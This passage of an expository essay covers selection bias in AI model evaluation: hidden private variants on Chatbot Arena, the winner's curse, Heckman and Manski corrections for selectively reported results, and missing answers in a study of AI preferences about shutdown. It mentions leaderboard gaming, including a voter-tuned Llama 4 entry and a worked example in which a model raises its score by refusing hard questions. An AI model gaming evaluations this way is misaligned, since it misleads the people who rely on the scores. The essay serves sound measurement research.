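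LMArena correctly pointed out that the identical copies' error margins, about 20 points each way, overlap. A 17-point gap is unremarkable between two scores that each have a standard deviation of 11. But LMArena's point doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who publishes the higher-scoring of two identical copies gains about six points on average from this noise. The 38-point gap between the larger models is about 2.2 times its standard error, so some of it is probably real.

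Even a few points can matter when so many models have similar scores. In the table, the inflation for 27 equally good variants after 1,000 votes is 22 points, which is larger than the gap that contained four other models.

### Variants tuned for voters

A variant can also be truly better at winning votes without being better at much else. Private testing helps developers find such variants and gives them users' requests to train on. When Singh and colleagues ran three variants instead of one, the share of requests they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

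"The Leaderboard Illusion" tested how much training on Chatbot Arena data helps by training a small model three times, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training mixture. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users, the model's win rate against Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. On MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, its score fell slightly, from 66.5% with no Arena data to 65.9% with 70%.

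LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters. This is a fair objection, since the gain could be a different size on Arena. But rankings on ArenaHard closely match those on Arena, and practice on users' requests very likely helps at least a little.

Llama 4 shows how this can mislead readers. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the operators said that Meta's entry, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was customized to appeal to human voters and that Meta should have made this clearer. They added the version available on Hugging Face as a separate entry. More votes for the experimental version would have made its rating more precise, but the rating would still have applied to a different model from the one people could download.

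### What Arena changed

Luck in the original votes doesn't carry over to new ones. Suppose a variant's rating is 22 points too high after 1,000 votes. If it receives 2,000 more votes after its release and all votes count equally, the inflation falls to a third, or about seven points. A rating based only on the new votes isn't inflated by the private choice of variant.

In its reply to the paper, LMArena promised to label a score provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. LMArena (2025) dropped the ten-model condition in the policy it published in September. Any score from an anonymous test now stays preliminary until the released model has enough fresh votes, though the policy doesn't specify how many. Under the policy, every developer may test several variants, and LMArena promises to publish a list of retired models.

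Arena's April 30 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), addressed the problem with Llama 4. A developer who wants a score listed before the official release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the entry if the two models turn out to differ or if the developer withdraws access within 30 days.

Arena's later *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* keeps these rules. Once a public model's test begins, nobody can stop it, and Arena will publish the score. But developers can still withdraw an unreleased model, and Arena still reports the results of anonymous tests only to the developers.

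Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit how many variants a developer could test, for example to three at a time. LMArena says it publishes scores only for available models so that users can check the results themselves. That rule is reasonable for a list that helps people choose a model, but LMArena could follow it and still publish how many variants each developer tested. Without that number, outsiders can't calculate how much a preliminary score is inflated.

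### How many hidden attempts a lead could survive

Outsiders don't know the number of hidden attempts, so Yang and Chen ask how many it would take to make a published lead unconvincing. This resembles the psychologist Robert Rosenthal's "file-drawer number" of 1979, the number of unpublished null results it would take to overturn a published finding.

A simple version needs only z, the lead divided by its standard error. Suppose z is 2.61. A model that is only as good as its rival has a 0.45% chance of a lead at least that large. With 11 independent attempts, the chance that at least one produces such a lead is 1 − 0.9955¹¹, or about 4.9%. With 12 it is 5.3%, so the lead is no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold.

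Real attempts aren't independent, for two reasons. Variants of one model tend to get the same questions right, and all their leads are measured against the same rival. If the rival had an unlucky day, every variant looks better. Yang and Chen combine both effects into r, the correlation between the variants' leads:

r = 1 − (1 − ρ) / (2 × (1 − ρ_b))

Here ρ is the correlation between the variants' scores and ρ_b is the correlation between a variant's score and the rival's. The chance that the best of k variants shows a lead of at least z, when all are exactly as good as the rival, is

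p = average over H of 1 − [Φ((z − √r × H) / √(1 − r))]^k

H is the luck that all the leads share, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For a given H, the remaining luck is independent across variants, so the expression in square brackets, raised to the power k, is the chance that every variant stays below z. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance that at least one reaches z, and averaging over H accounts for the shared luck.

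For each possible value of ρ, the sensitivity curve gives the largest k for which p is at most 5%. Yang and Chen calculated the curve for the top model in a set of 395 from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages scores on six fixed benchmarks. That model's z was 2.61. The last column below also allows for errors in estimating the standard error and ρ_b.

| Assumed correlation between variants | Hidden attempts the lead survives | With estimation errors allowed for |
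|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 13 | 7 |
| 0.56 | 17 | 8 |
| 0.71 | 30 | 11 |
| 0.86 | 165 | 30 |

The answer depends almost entirely on ρ, the correlation between variants, which outsiders can't observe. If the developer had tried 27 variants, the number Meta tested on Arena, the lead would hold up only if ρ was at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for estimation errors. ρ also has to be the lowest correlation between any two variants, because the average can be misleading. If a developer has 26 near-copies and one very different variant, the average correlation is high, but the different variant still gives the developer an extra chance to get lucky.

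Measuring similar public models doesn't settle the matter. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and tested them on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, and GSM8K, which has 1,319. Across all the questions together, the variants' results had a typical correlation of 0.90. But the leaderboard gives each benchmark equal weight, and the GSM8K average is much noisier because it covers fewer questions. GSM8K therefore caused 91% of the random variation in the combined score. The variants also agreed much less on GSM8K than on MMLU, so the correlation of their combined scores was only 0.46.

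For 27 attempts, the earlier formula gives an inflation of 0.6 standard deviations if the correlation is 0.90 and 1.5 if it is 0.46. Assuming 0.90 when the correlation is actually 0.46 would miss more than half of the inflation.

Even the correlation of 0.46 depends on what counts as luck. It applies if a new version of MMLU would contain different questions on the same subjects. If the subjects could change too, the variants' scores would rise and fall together much more, and the correlation would be 0.92. Neither assumption is obviously right, which is a good reason to publish a curve instead of a single result.

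Yang and Chen then audited 394 claims about the same set of models. Each claim was that a model was better than the next-ranked model from a different developer. Even without allowing for hidden attempts, 391 failed the ordinary test for statistical significance, which requires a z of at least 1.645. The median z was 0.17, and two equally good models would produce a lead at least that large 43% of the time.

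The audit's results mean that most one-place differences on this leaderboard gave readers almost no information about which model was better. With 395 models in the set, neighbors were bound to have similar scores. A failed test between two neighbors doesn't show that the lower one is as good, and the audit doesn't cast doubt on a claim that the first model beats the hundredth.

Hidden attempts could change the result only for the three claims that passed. The third-ranked model's lead has a z of 1.81 and fails with as few as three attempts. The first-ranked model's lead fails with 27 attempts if the correlation is 0.56. The second-ranked model was too similar to its rival for the formula to apply at that correlation, but its lead survives Bonferroni's correction, a cruder method that works for any correlation. These attempts are hypothetical, since nobody has shown that developers on this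 leaderboard tested variants in secret.

The method also assumes that the developer chose all its variants before seeing any scores. A developer who studies the first results and trains new variants to improve on them can gain more than the curve predicts.

### The winner's curse with nothing hidden

A leaderboard that publishes every attempt still overstates its winner, because being first takes some luck as well as ability. Economists call this the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, show that it affects every rank. Among models with the same true ability, those near the top of the group have had good luck and those near the bottom have had bad luck. The bias at rank k is

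bias(k) = expected value of (observed score − true score) for whichever model finishes at rank k

Xu and colleagues estimate this bias by rerunning the leaderboard on random samples of its own tasks. They:

1. draw m of the N tasks at random, with replacement, where m is smaller than N;
2. rank all the models on those tasks;
3. subtract the full-benchmark score of the model at rank k from its score on the sample;
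4. average this difference over thousands of samples;
5. multiply the average by √(m/N), because smaller samples are noisier than the full benchmark.

Using fewer tasks in each resample helps when scores are close. If two equally good models scored 79.2% and 78.8%, the gap is due to chance, but the first model would still come out ahead more often in resamples of the usual size. In smaller resamples, the noise is much larger than such gaps, so each model comes out ahead about equally often, as equally good models should.

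SWE-bench Verified tests bug fixing with 500 tasks. A February 2026 snapshot has 173 entries, each combining a model with the software that runs it. Two entries tied for first at 79.2%. Using samples of 268 tasks, Xu and colleagues estimated that bias raised the top scores by 0.90 points, and correcting for it lowers both to 78.3%. The two leaders finished first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the samples, and the third-place entry in 26.4%. Thirteen entries were close enough to share the top tier.

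Across 14 benchmarks, the corrections to the top model's score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and seven were larger than one point. The largest was for LiveBench's instruction-following test, where the leader's score dropped from 86.8% to 82.9%. That test had only 50 tasks for 81 models. Halving the bias takes about four times as many tasks.

To check the correction, Xu and colleagues ranked models on a random half of each benchmark and then scored the winner on the other half. The winner's score was too high by 2.38 points on average before the correction and by 0.73 after it. In a simulation of SWE-bench Verified, where the true scores were known, the average bias fell from 1.41 points to 0.21. The typical error on a single leaderboard fell much less, from 1.97 points to 1.55, because the method removes only the average effect of luck, and a particular winner may have been more or less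 lucky than average.

The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, seven of them by less than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues recommend that developers claim a record only when the lead exceeds the estimated inflation. But the previous record was inflated too, so part of the inflation cancels when the two scores are subtracted. A small gain is therefore weak evidence of progress, though it may still be real.

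The correction also covers only the entries on the leaderboard. If a developer privately tests 27 variants and submits the best, only that one appears, and resampling the tasks can't reveal the other 26. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that selective reporting adds a separate bias, which can also arise when researchers choose among datasets instead of model variants. An operator who can run the published model on fresh tasks doesn't need to know how many variants the developer tested, because the developer couldn't have used the results on those tasks to choose which variant to submit.

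## Correcting for researchers' choice of datasets in Papers with Code

Papers with Code was a website that gathered results from machine-learning papers and ranked methods on each dataset. It hosted more than 1,500 leaderboards and shut down in July 2025, according to Coursera. The site's evaluation tables are still available in Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive*.

Researchers chose which datasets to report on in each paper. If a method has no score on a dataset, they may never have run it there, may have run out of space in the paper, or may have disliked the result. Unlike the hidden variants on Chatbot Arena, these methods are public, and only some of their results are missing. To estimate how all the methods would do on a dataset, one can try to model how researchers choose what to report, or work out what can be concluded from the known scores without such a model.

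### Heckman's two equations

The economist James Heckman published the best-known model of this kind in 1979. A typical use is the study of wages, which economists can observe only for people who have jobs. Applied to benchmark results, it has one equation for whether authors report a score and another for the score itself:

authors report the score if c + u > 0

score = f + e

Here c reflects the known facts that make reporting more or less likely, such as the dataset's popularity, and u is everything else that affects the decision to report. The score an analyst would expect from the known facts is f, and e is the difference between the actual score and f. Heckman assumed that u and e follow a joint normal distribution, in which u has standard deviation 1, e has standard deviation σ, and their correlation is ρ.

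If ρ is zero, the gaps depend only on known facts, so the scores are missing at random. If ρ is positive, authors are more likely to report a score when it is better than the known facts would suggest. Reported scores then average

f + ρσλ, where λ = φ(c) / Φ(c)

Φ(c) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below c, which is also the probability that authors report the score. φ(c) is the height of the standard normal curve at c. The ratio λ = φ(c)/Φ(c) is the average value of u among reported scores, and scores are ρσ points higher on average for each unit of u.

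When authors report half of the scores, c is 0, so λ is 0.399 / 0.5, or about 0.80. With a correlation of 0.5 and a spread of 10 points, reported scores are too high by 0.5 × 10 × 0.80, or 4 points. The bias grows as authors report less:

| Share of scores reported | λ | Excess in reported scores |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.19 | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 0.80 | 4.0 points |
| 23.3% | 1.31 | 6.6 points |
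| 10% | 1.75 | 8.8 points |

To remove the bias, an analyst needs an estimate of ρσ, which Heckman's two-step method provides. The analyst first fits a probit regression to the full and empty cells to estimate how likely authors were to report each score, and uses those estimates to calculate λ for each cell. The analyst then fits an ordinary regression to the reported scores, with λ as an extra variable alongside the known facts. The coefficient on λ is the estimate of ρσ.

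### Why something must affect reporting but not the score

The method works poorly when the same facts predict both reporting and scores. Suppose authors report 31% of the scores of weak methods, 50% for average ones and 69% for strong ones, with c rising in equal steps from −0.5 to 0.5. If ρσ is 5, the bias is 5.7 points for weak methods, 4.0 for average ones and 2.5 for strong ones. A straight line from 5.7 to 2.5 would give 4.1 for average methods, so the regression can attribute nearly all of the bias to an ordinary effect of strength. Only the difference between 4.0 and 4.1 distinguishes selection from such an effect, and its size depends on the assumption that the errors are normal.

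We can avoid this problem with an exclusion restriction, which is the assumption that some variable affects whether authors report a score but not the score itself. For example, suppose two conferences attract equally good papers, whose methods would average 60 on some dataset. One has a tight page limit, so its authors report a score on the dataset in 30% of papers, compared with 70% at the other. If ρσ is 5, the reported scores average 65.8 at the conference with the tight limit and 62.5 at the other.

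If page limits don't affect scores, the 3.3-point difference must come from selection. λ is 1.16 at the first conference and 0.50 at the second, so dividing 3.3 by the difference of 0.66 gives the correct ρσ of 5. Subtracting 5 × 1.16 from 65.8 then recovers the true average of 60.

Researchers often use the correction without such a variable. *Is the Magic Still There?* (Bushway, Johnson and Slocum, 2007) reviewed 25 articles in *Criminology* that used some form of Heckman's method and found that only four had a potentially valid exclusion restriction. Without an exclusion restriction, the corrected estimate can be so imprecise that the uncorrected estimate is often closer to the truth. *The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique* (Puhani, 2000) reviewed simulation studies and strongly recommended checking how closely λ tracks the other variables before choosing a method.

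### Do release dates and page limits qualify?

*Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, a July 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Gunner Levi Howe, suggests two candidates for benchmark results: a dataset's release date and a conference's page limit.

A dataset's release date affects reporting, because authors can't use a dataset that doesn't exist yet and may skip one that few rivals have used. But it is also related to scores. Researchers often build a new dataset because methods have nearly solved the old one, so newer datasets tend to be harder. Adjusting for each dataset's difficulty doesn't solve this problem, because every method tested on a dataset shares the same release date, so the adjustment also removes all the variation in release date.

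The age of the dataset when a paper came out varies between papers, but it depends on the paper's date, and later methods are usually better. If the analyst also adjusts for the paper's date, the dataset's age is just the difference between two dates already accounted for. It can then help only if reporting changes unevenly with age, for example by jumping when a dataset becomes standard.

Page limits look more promising, since describing a method in fewer pages doesn't change its score. The main worry is that conferences with different limits attract different papers. Comparing papers at one conference just before and after it changed its limit would reduce this problem. But many conferences allow long appendices, so the limit may barely affect what authors report. Bushway and colleagues point out that a variable with little influence on selection doesn't correct for it.

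They also argue that researchers have to defend an exclusion restriction with knowledge of the subject, not just statistics. Huber and Mellace (2014), in *Testing exclusion restrictions and additive separability in sample selection models*, devised statistical tests of the exclusion restriction together with another assumption about the selection process. A failed test shows that at least one assumption is wrong, but not which one.

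### Howe's simulation

Howe tested how much the exclusion restriction matters using artificial data for which the truth was known. Each run had 2,000 data points, and about half had hidden outcomes. The correlation ρ was 0.9 in the hardest setting. Howe fitted neural networks to the visible outcomes and checked how often their 90% intervals contained new outcomes, focusing on the region where at most 30% of outcomes were visible.

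When there was a variable that affected only selection, the two-step method's intervals contained 88.9% of the new outcomes, close to the intended 90%. Without such a variable, they contained 40.3%. Intervals from networks with no correction contained 64.4% and 28.8%, respectively.

A version of Heckman's method that fits both equations at once still produced intervals that contained 84.7% of the outcomes without the variable, but mainly because the intervals were wide. Its predictions were off by 0.58 on average, which is more than the standard deviation of the noise, 0.5.

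Reweighting did badly even in the easier setting. Howe gave the networks the true probability that each outcome would be visible, given everything except the outcome itself, and weighted the rare kinds of data point more heavily. The intervals covered only 43.1% of new outcomes, fewer than they covered without correction.

Suppose, for example, that methods average 60 on both a popular dataset and an obscure one, and authors report 90% of scores on the first and 10% on the second. With a ρσ of 5, the reported averages are 61.0 and 68.8. Pooling all the reported scores gives 61.8, because most come from the popular dataset. Weighting the datasets equally gives 64.9, which is farther from the true average of 60 because the most heavily selected scores count for more. This problem doesn't arise when an evaluator chooses at random which scores to leave out.

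The simulation favors Heckman's method because the noise followed exactly the distribution the method assumes. Howe also hid outcomes in two real datasets, one on house prices and one on wine quality. Where few outcomes were visible, the two-step method's intervals were the best calibrated among the methods that didn't use the hidden outcomes, but no method reached 90% coverage there.

### What happened on the archive

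Howe then applied the model to an archived copy of Papers with Code. For each task, such as machine translation, Howe used the eight datasets with the most reported results. Howe predicted each score from the dataset and the method's other scores, and used the same information to predict whether authors would report it, so the model had no exclusion restriction.

Eight of the 13 fits failed, with an estimated ρ of exactly 1 or −1. Such estimates are a common sign that the data can't determine ρ. They imply a perfect correlation between the unknown influences on reporting and the unexplained part of the score, which isn't believable.

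The other estimates differed in sign. Using results on ImageNet, Howe estimated a ρ of 0.87 for results on ImageNet-ReaL, a relabeled version of the ImageNet photographs. The estimate for machine translation was −0.90. With half of the scores reported and a spread of 10 points, correcting with the first estimate would lower the average by 7 points, and correcting with the second would raise it by 7. The negative estimate would also mean that translation researchers preferred to report results that were worse than expected.

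This is a small exploratory analysis by one author, and it mixes different kinds of papers and measures of performance. Howe presents it as a warning about the method, not as an estimate of selective reporting. A programming error is unlikely to have caused the breakdowns, because Howe's code reproduced published results for a health-insurance dataset almost exactly.

An analyst who can't estimate ρ can still see how much it matters. Suppose 23.3% of scores are visible, as in the BenchPress table, they average 60, and the spread is 10 points. If every score had the same chance of being visible, the corrected average would be 60 with a ρ of zero, 56 with 0.3, 53 with 0.5 and 48 with 0.9. These figures depend on the assumed normal distribution and spread.

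### Assuming nothing about the missing scores

The economist Charles Manski took a different approach in 1989, which was to ask what the data show if nobody knows anything about why results are missing. It starts from an identity:

average of all scores = share seen × average seen + share missing × average missing

Only the average of the missing scores is unknown, and it must lie between 0 and 100. If 23.3% of scores are seen and average 60, they contribute 0.233 × 60, or 14 points. The missing scores can contribute from 0 to 76.7 points, so the average of all scores lies between 14 and 91.

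The width of that range, in points, is the percentage of scores that are missing. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) gives a short history of the idea. The statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested a similar worst-case analysis of surveys in 1954, but Cochran later decided that the resulting ranges were too wide to be useful.

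Wide ranges are a real drawback, but an analyst can narrow them with assumptions much weaker than Heckman's. For example, Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, discuss limits on how far the missing results may differ from the known ones, which they have also applied to people who don't answer election polls. Here is what several assumptions would do to the range from 14 to 91:

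| Assumption about the average of the missing scores | Average of all scores |
|---|---|
| None | 14 to 91 |
| At least 25, the score from guessing among four options | 33 to 91 |
| No higher than the seen average | 14 to 60 |
| Within 20 points of the seen average | 45 to 75 |
| 0 to 20 points below the seen average | 45 to 60 |
| 0 to 10 points below the seen average | 52 to 60 |
| Equal to the seen average | 60 |

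In *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, Manski (2003) proposed a "law of decreasing credibility", that conclusions become less believable as the assumptions behind them get stronger. Even the assumption that missing scores are no higher than observed ones could be wrong, because researchers may leave out weak results but also skip old, easy datasets on which a modern method would score nearly 100.

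An exclusion restriction can also narrow the range without assuming a normal distribution. At the conference with the tight page limit, authors reported 30% of scores, with an average of 65.8, so the average of all scores there lies between 20 and 90. At the other, they reported 70%, with an average of 62.5, so the average lies between 44 and 74. If the true average is the same at both conferences, it must lie in both ranges, which means between 44 and 74. Heckman's method gave exactly 60 from the same numbers because it added assumptions about the errors.

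This version also allows a partial check of the exclusion restriction. If the two ranges didn't overlap, the true averages couldn't be equal, so the restriction would be false.

Bounds are most useful when few results are missing. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) tests how well AI models predict real people's answers to questions, given different kinds of information about them. One analysis allowed the error to take any possible value whenever a model gave no valid answer. Among the 430 people tested, it was still clear which kind of information gave the smaller error in 256 of 270 comparisons. That number fell to 102 when the analysis also allowed for the chance that other participants would have given different results, so the missing answers caused much less uncertainty than the choice of participants.

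When many results are missing, another option is to look for new information about them. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) proposes using language models to extract clues about missing outcomes from text, and using these clues to tighten the bounds without treating them as perfect substitutes.

### Testing whether authors hide computing costs

Researchers can sometimes test for selective reporting directly, because some papers give information about a result but leave out the number. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (Manso, Fu and Thompson, 2026) collected comparisons between AI and other methods of scientific analysis, such as traditional statistics and physical simulations. Every paper the comparisons came from reported at least roughly which method needed more computing, but many gave no figures.

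Manso and colleagues asked whether authors gave cost figures more often when AI performed better, and found no link in 1,122 comparisons where AI replaced another method (p = 0.81). This is some evidence that authors don't decide whether to give cost figures based on AI's performance alone.

But the more obvious suspicion is that authors leave out the cost when it is high, and this test compared reporting with performance, not with cost. The paper's own tables allow a rough check:

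| Result for AI | Comparisons | Share with cost figures |
|---|---|---|
| Better and no more expensive | 237 | 45% |
| Worse but no more expensive | 156 | 58% |
| Better but more expensive | 512 | 38% |
| Worse and more expensive | 217 | 22% |

(The researchers counted a few ties in performance as "better" or "worse" to form these groups.)

Authors gave cost figures in 50% of the comparisons where AI was no more expensive and in 33% of those where it was more expensive. They gave them least often when AI was both more expensive and worse in performance. The overall test did not detect this because authors gave cost figures more often for worse performance when AI was no more expensive, but less often when it was more expensive, and these patterns largely canceled out.

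The gap between 50% and 33% doesn't prove that anyone hid an unfavorable figure. Authors who compare AI with simulations report the computation required more often than those who compare it with traditional statistics, and AI usually needs less computation than simulations. This accounts for about a third of the gap, and differences between scientific fields may account for more. Authors may also measure computing time carefully only when speed is their method's main advantage.

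A missing figure is weak evidence that AI was more expensive. Authors gave no figure in 67% of the comparisons where AI was more expensive and in 50% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. Knowing only that the figure is missing raises the probability that AI was more expensive from 65% to 71%.

The true ratio could be higher, because the test excluded the papers where selective reporting was most likely. Manso and colleagues screened 880 papers that compared methods, but kept only the 268 that reported performance and said anything about cost. The data therefore exclude any paper that left out cost because AI was expensive. They also exclude any comparison that researchers ran but didn't report.

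## A preference study in which some models gave no usable answer

In the earlier cases, people decided which results to produce or publish. A result can also be missing because the tested model refused a question or gave an answer that nobody could score. A tester who drops these responses may be removing the most unusual behavior in the study.

In August 2026, some models gave no usable answer in Hung's study *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*. Earlier studies disagreed about whether AI models have consistent preferences, but each used different questions and models. Hung therefore tested eight models on the same 15 outcomes, such as shutdown, repetitive work and losing memory between conversations, using five question formats, or "instruments". In one, the model chooses between two outcomes, and in another it predicts its own choice. Two more offer the model points with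 a rising penalty, described in numbers or in words, and record where it stops. In the last, the model directly states an exchange rate between outcomes.

Hung ran everything five times, which gives 8 × 5 × 15 × 5 = 3,000 cells, and 158 of them had no usable score. Hermes, which Nous Research built from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, was missing 114 of its 375 scores (30.4%). Claude Opus 4.8 was missing 39 (10.4%), and Llama itself was missing five. The other five models had no missing scores.

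| Model | Usable answers | Refusals | Malformed answers | Answers cut off | Cells lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 37.1% | 1.3% | 54.3% | 32.4% | 30.4% |
| Claude | 63.3% | 18.4% | 14.7% | 0.1% | 10.4% |
| Llama | 91.1% | 0.3% | 8.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| Each of the other five | 98.5–100% | 0–0.2% | 0–0.9% | 0–0.8% | 0% |

(A cut-off answer can also count as malformed, or even as usable.)

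About 70% of Hermes's cells still had a score, although only 37% of its answers were usable. Each score combines several answers, so a cell can still have a score when some answers are missing, but that score is noisier. The count of empty cells therefore understates how much information about Hermes was lost.

### What the two failures reveal

Hung gives two causes for the unusable answers. The first is that Hermes repeatedly hit the length limit. This shows that Hermes handles these questions badly, but not whether it prefers to avoid being shut down. Hung suggests raising the limit, but that could fix at most about half of the failures, because nearly 63% of Hermes's answers were unusable and only 32% were cut off. In a pilot, the cut-off answers had also gone off task, so a higher limit might only have produced more irrelevant text.

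The second cause is that every scorable answer Claude gave to the exchange-rate questions was zero. If a model answers zero for both shutdown and repetitive work, nobody can tell which it minds more. But the zeros don't fully explain the lost cells. The exchange-rate questions cover 75 of Claude's cells, yet Claude lost only 39 in total, and Gemini lost none despite answering zero 96% of the time. Claude's refusals and malformed answers probably caused many of the losses. The zeros are a separate problem because they fill cells with scores that contain no information about Claude's priorities.

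A constant zero might mean that Claude would trade nothing for any of these outcomes, or it might be a polite way of declining to give an amount. The question may also invite zeros. Gemini's answers suggest that the question is responsible, as does the instrument's overall rate of usable answers, which was 71.9%, compared with 92.3% for the instrument that describes costs in words. Hung proposes asking for a number within a fixed range. If Claude still chose the same value every time, the cause would more likely be the model than the question.

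### The cost of dropping incomplete cases

Hung's main analysis splits the variation in scores into parts due to the model, the instrument, the outcome and their combinations. The method needs a score in every cell, so Hung used complete-case analysis, which drops every case that has a gap. The largest complete subset with all the instruments and outcomes contains five models and 1,875 cells, or 62.5% of the total. Because 158 scores were missing, the analysis also left out 967 scores that did exist, including all of Llama's, which had only about five missing cells.

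In the remaining data, differences between models that held across instruments had a variance of 0.0279. Differences that changed with the instrument had a variance of 0.1963. The instrument-dependent share is therefore

0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279) = 87.6%

In 200 simulated studies with no instrument effect, this share never exceeded 44.2%. An apparent difference between two models' preferences may therefore depend mostly on how the question was asked.

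Dropping the three models could have raised that figure. The five remaining models ranked the outcomes similarly, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.95. Claude's correlations with those five averaged 0.44, Llama's 0.52 and Hermes's 0.22. Noise explains part of these lower correlations, especially for Hermes. But if Claude's priorities really are different, including it would increase the stable differences between models. Those differences are in the denominator, so including Claude could lower the figure.

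Hung's checks can't show whether including Claude, Llama and Hermes would change the result, because all three were missing from every check. Leaving out each of the other five models in turn gave shares from 78% to 93%, and recovering answers from the first lines of cut-off responses changed the result only from 87.6% to 87.9%. The instrument effect is large enough that it would probably remain if the three models were included, but the exact figure applies to five models that mostly agree.

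A likelihood-based method that allows for missing data could use all 2,842 scores. It would still require the assumption that the data are missing at random, which is doubtful if Claude refuses most often when it has a strong preference.

### When a missing number has a known limit

Some gaps come with exact information about what is missing. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), but companies that host models often reveal only the most likely tokens. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (June 2026), Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues studied when an open model can explain a closed one. For six hosted models, they could see only the 19 most likely tokens.

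On true-or-false questions, the study compared the two labels using log-odds, ln(P(true) / P(false)). Suppose a model gives "true" a probability of 99.9%, the 19th token listed has 0.001%, and "false" isn't listed. The probability of "false" is then at most 0.001%, so the log-odds are at least ln(99.9 / 0.001), or about 11.5. Statisticians call such an unlisted probability censored. It is missing not at random, because small probabilities are the ones left off the list, but the analyst knows the rule that excludes them.

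This happened often on some benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Task | Label scores missing, by hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | True-or-false questions about a passage | 0.2–9.4% |
| WinoGrande | Choosing a word to fill a blank | 9.1–24.0% |
| RACE | Reading-exam questions | 0.3–32.9% |
| ANLI | Judging whether one statement follows from another | 13.5–51.0% |

Chlenski and colleagues also deleted one sentence at a time from each BoolQ prompt and measured how much the log-odds changed. They used R² to measure how well the changes in one model matched those in another. In the main analysis, they excluded cases with a missing label. As a check, they filled each undefined change with a value slightly more extreme than any they observed for that model.

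| Pair of models | Median R², gaps excluded | Median R², gaps filled |
|---|---|---|
| Two open models (no gaps) | 0.399 | 0.399 |
| One open, one hosted | 0.404 | 0.165 |
| Two hosted | 0.521 | 0.133 |

For GPT-4.1, the filled values made up 15% of the changes but accounted for 81% of the variance. Each was plus or minus 59 units, while 99% of the observed changes were smaller than 42. A label disappears when the model is nearly certain of the other one, so a missing label doesn't mean that the deleted sentence had a very large effect.

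If "false" is missing both before and after the deletion, the known limit may put both log-odds at 11.5 or more, but the difference between them could still be anything. Excluding these cases is safer than inventing extreme values, but it removes the cases in which a hosted model was most confident. Pairs that included GPT-4.1 typically kept only 75% of the cases. The 0.404 therefore measures how well open and hosted models match when the hosted model is less sure of its answer.

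An analyst who wants to estimate the probability itself can use the limit directly, with a method the economist James Tobin described in 1958. For each hidden value, the method uses the probability that the value falls below the limit. The analyst does not have to choose a number to fill the gap, but must assume how the values are distributed.

### Simulated gaps in ability estimates

Qu and colleagues tested ability estimates on simulated data, in which 1,000 models with known abilities answered 1,000 questions. They estimated the abilities by applying item response theory to individual questions, and compared their own fitting method with four existing tools. They repeated the test for each of the three kinds of missing data.

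To simulate results missing completely at random, they deleted up to 80% of the answers by chance. Accuracy fell as they deleted more, but their method and three of the tools did about equally well. To simulate results missing at random, they made deletion likelier toward the bottom and right of the table, and the methods compared in much the same way. This second test was easier than its name suggests, because the simulation assigned abilities and difficulties at random, so a model's position in the table was unrelated to its answers. By the usual definition, these answers were also missing completely at random, although the gaps were unevenly spread.

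To simulate results missing not at random, Qu and colleagues randomly selected questions and deleted every wrong answer to them. The standard package mirt then produced no estimates, even when relatively few results were missing, while the new method still ranked the models accurately.

That is an advantage, but this kind of selection is fairly mild. A question with only right answers left can't separate strong models from weak ones, so the ranking can come from the untouched questions. The deletion rule also applied equally to all models. If only one model's wrong answers had disappeared, the fit would have overrated that model without any warning. An error message from mirt is inconvenient, but it at least shows the analyst that there is a problem.

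Qu and colleagues also list safety refusals as a possible cause of results missing completely at random. That makes sense if a filter blocks requests haphazardly, but not if a model refuses the questions it would get wrong.

### When dropping incomplete cases is reasonable

Kearns's (2025) master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where 181 of 4,576 models had incomplete scores. Kearns found no relationship between the missing scores and model size, publication date or overall performance, and dropped the 181 models.

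The check can't rule out a link between whether a score is missing and what it would have been, but such a link is unlikely to matter much. The leaderboard ran the tests itself and took the option the model rated most probable as its answer to each multiple-choice question, so no model could refuse or give a rambling answer. The incomplete models are also only 4% of the total. If the other 4,395 averaged 50%, the average for all 4,576 would be between 48% and 52%, whatever the missing models scored.

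Only 5.3% of the cells in Hung's study were missing, a similar share. They had a worse effect because they were concentrated in three of the eight models, and the method required dropping each of those models entirely.

### Refusals, time-outs and crashes

Testers can count a missing answer as a failure, exclude it, rerun the question or report it separately, and the choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose models A and B take the same 100-question test. A gets 64 right and 16 wrong, refuses 12 and crashes on eight. B answers every question and gets 70 right, including 66 of the 80 that A answered and four of the 20 that A didn't. When the tester reruns the eight questions on which A crashed, A gets two right.

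| Treatment of A's 20 gaps | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 64% | 70% |
| Exclude them for A only | 80% | 70% |
| Exclude the same questions for both | 80% | 82.5% |
| Rerun the crashes and count refusals as failures | 66% | 70% |

A leads only in the second row, because the 20 hard questions it skipped still count toward B's score there. When skipped questions are excluded only for the model that skipped them, that model can raise its score by refusing difficult questions. For this reason, *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark based on Japanese medical licensing exams, counts every refusal, unreadable answer and missing output as wrong.

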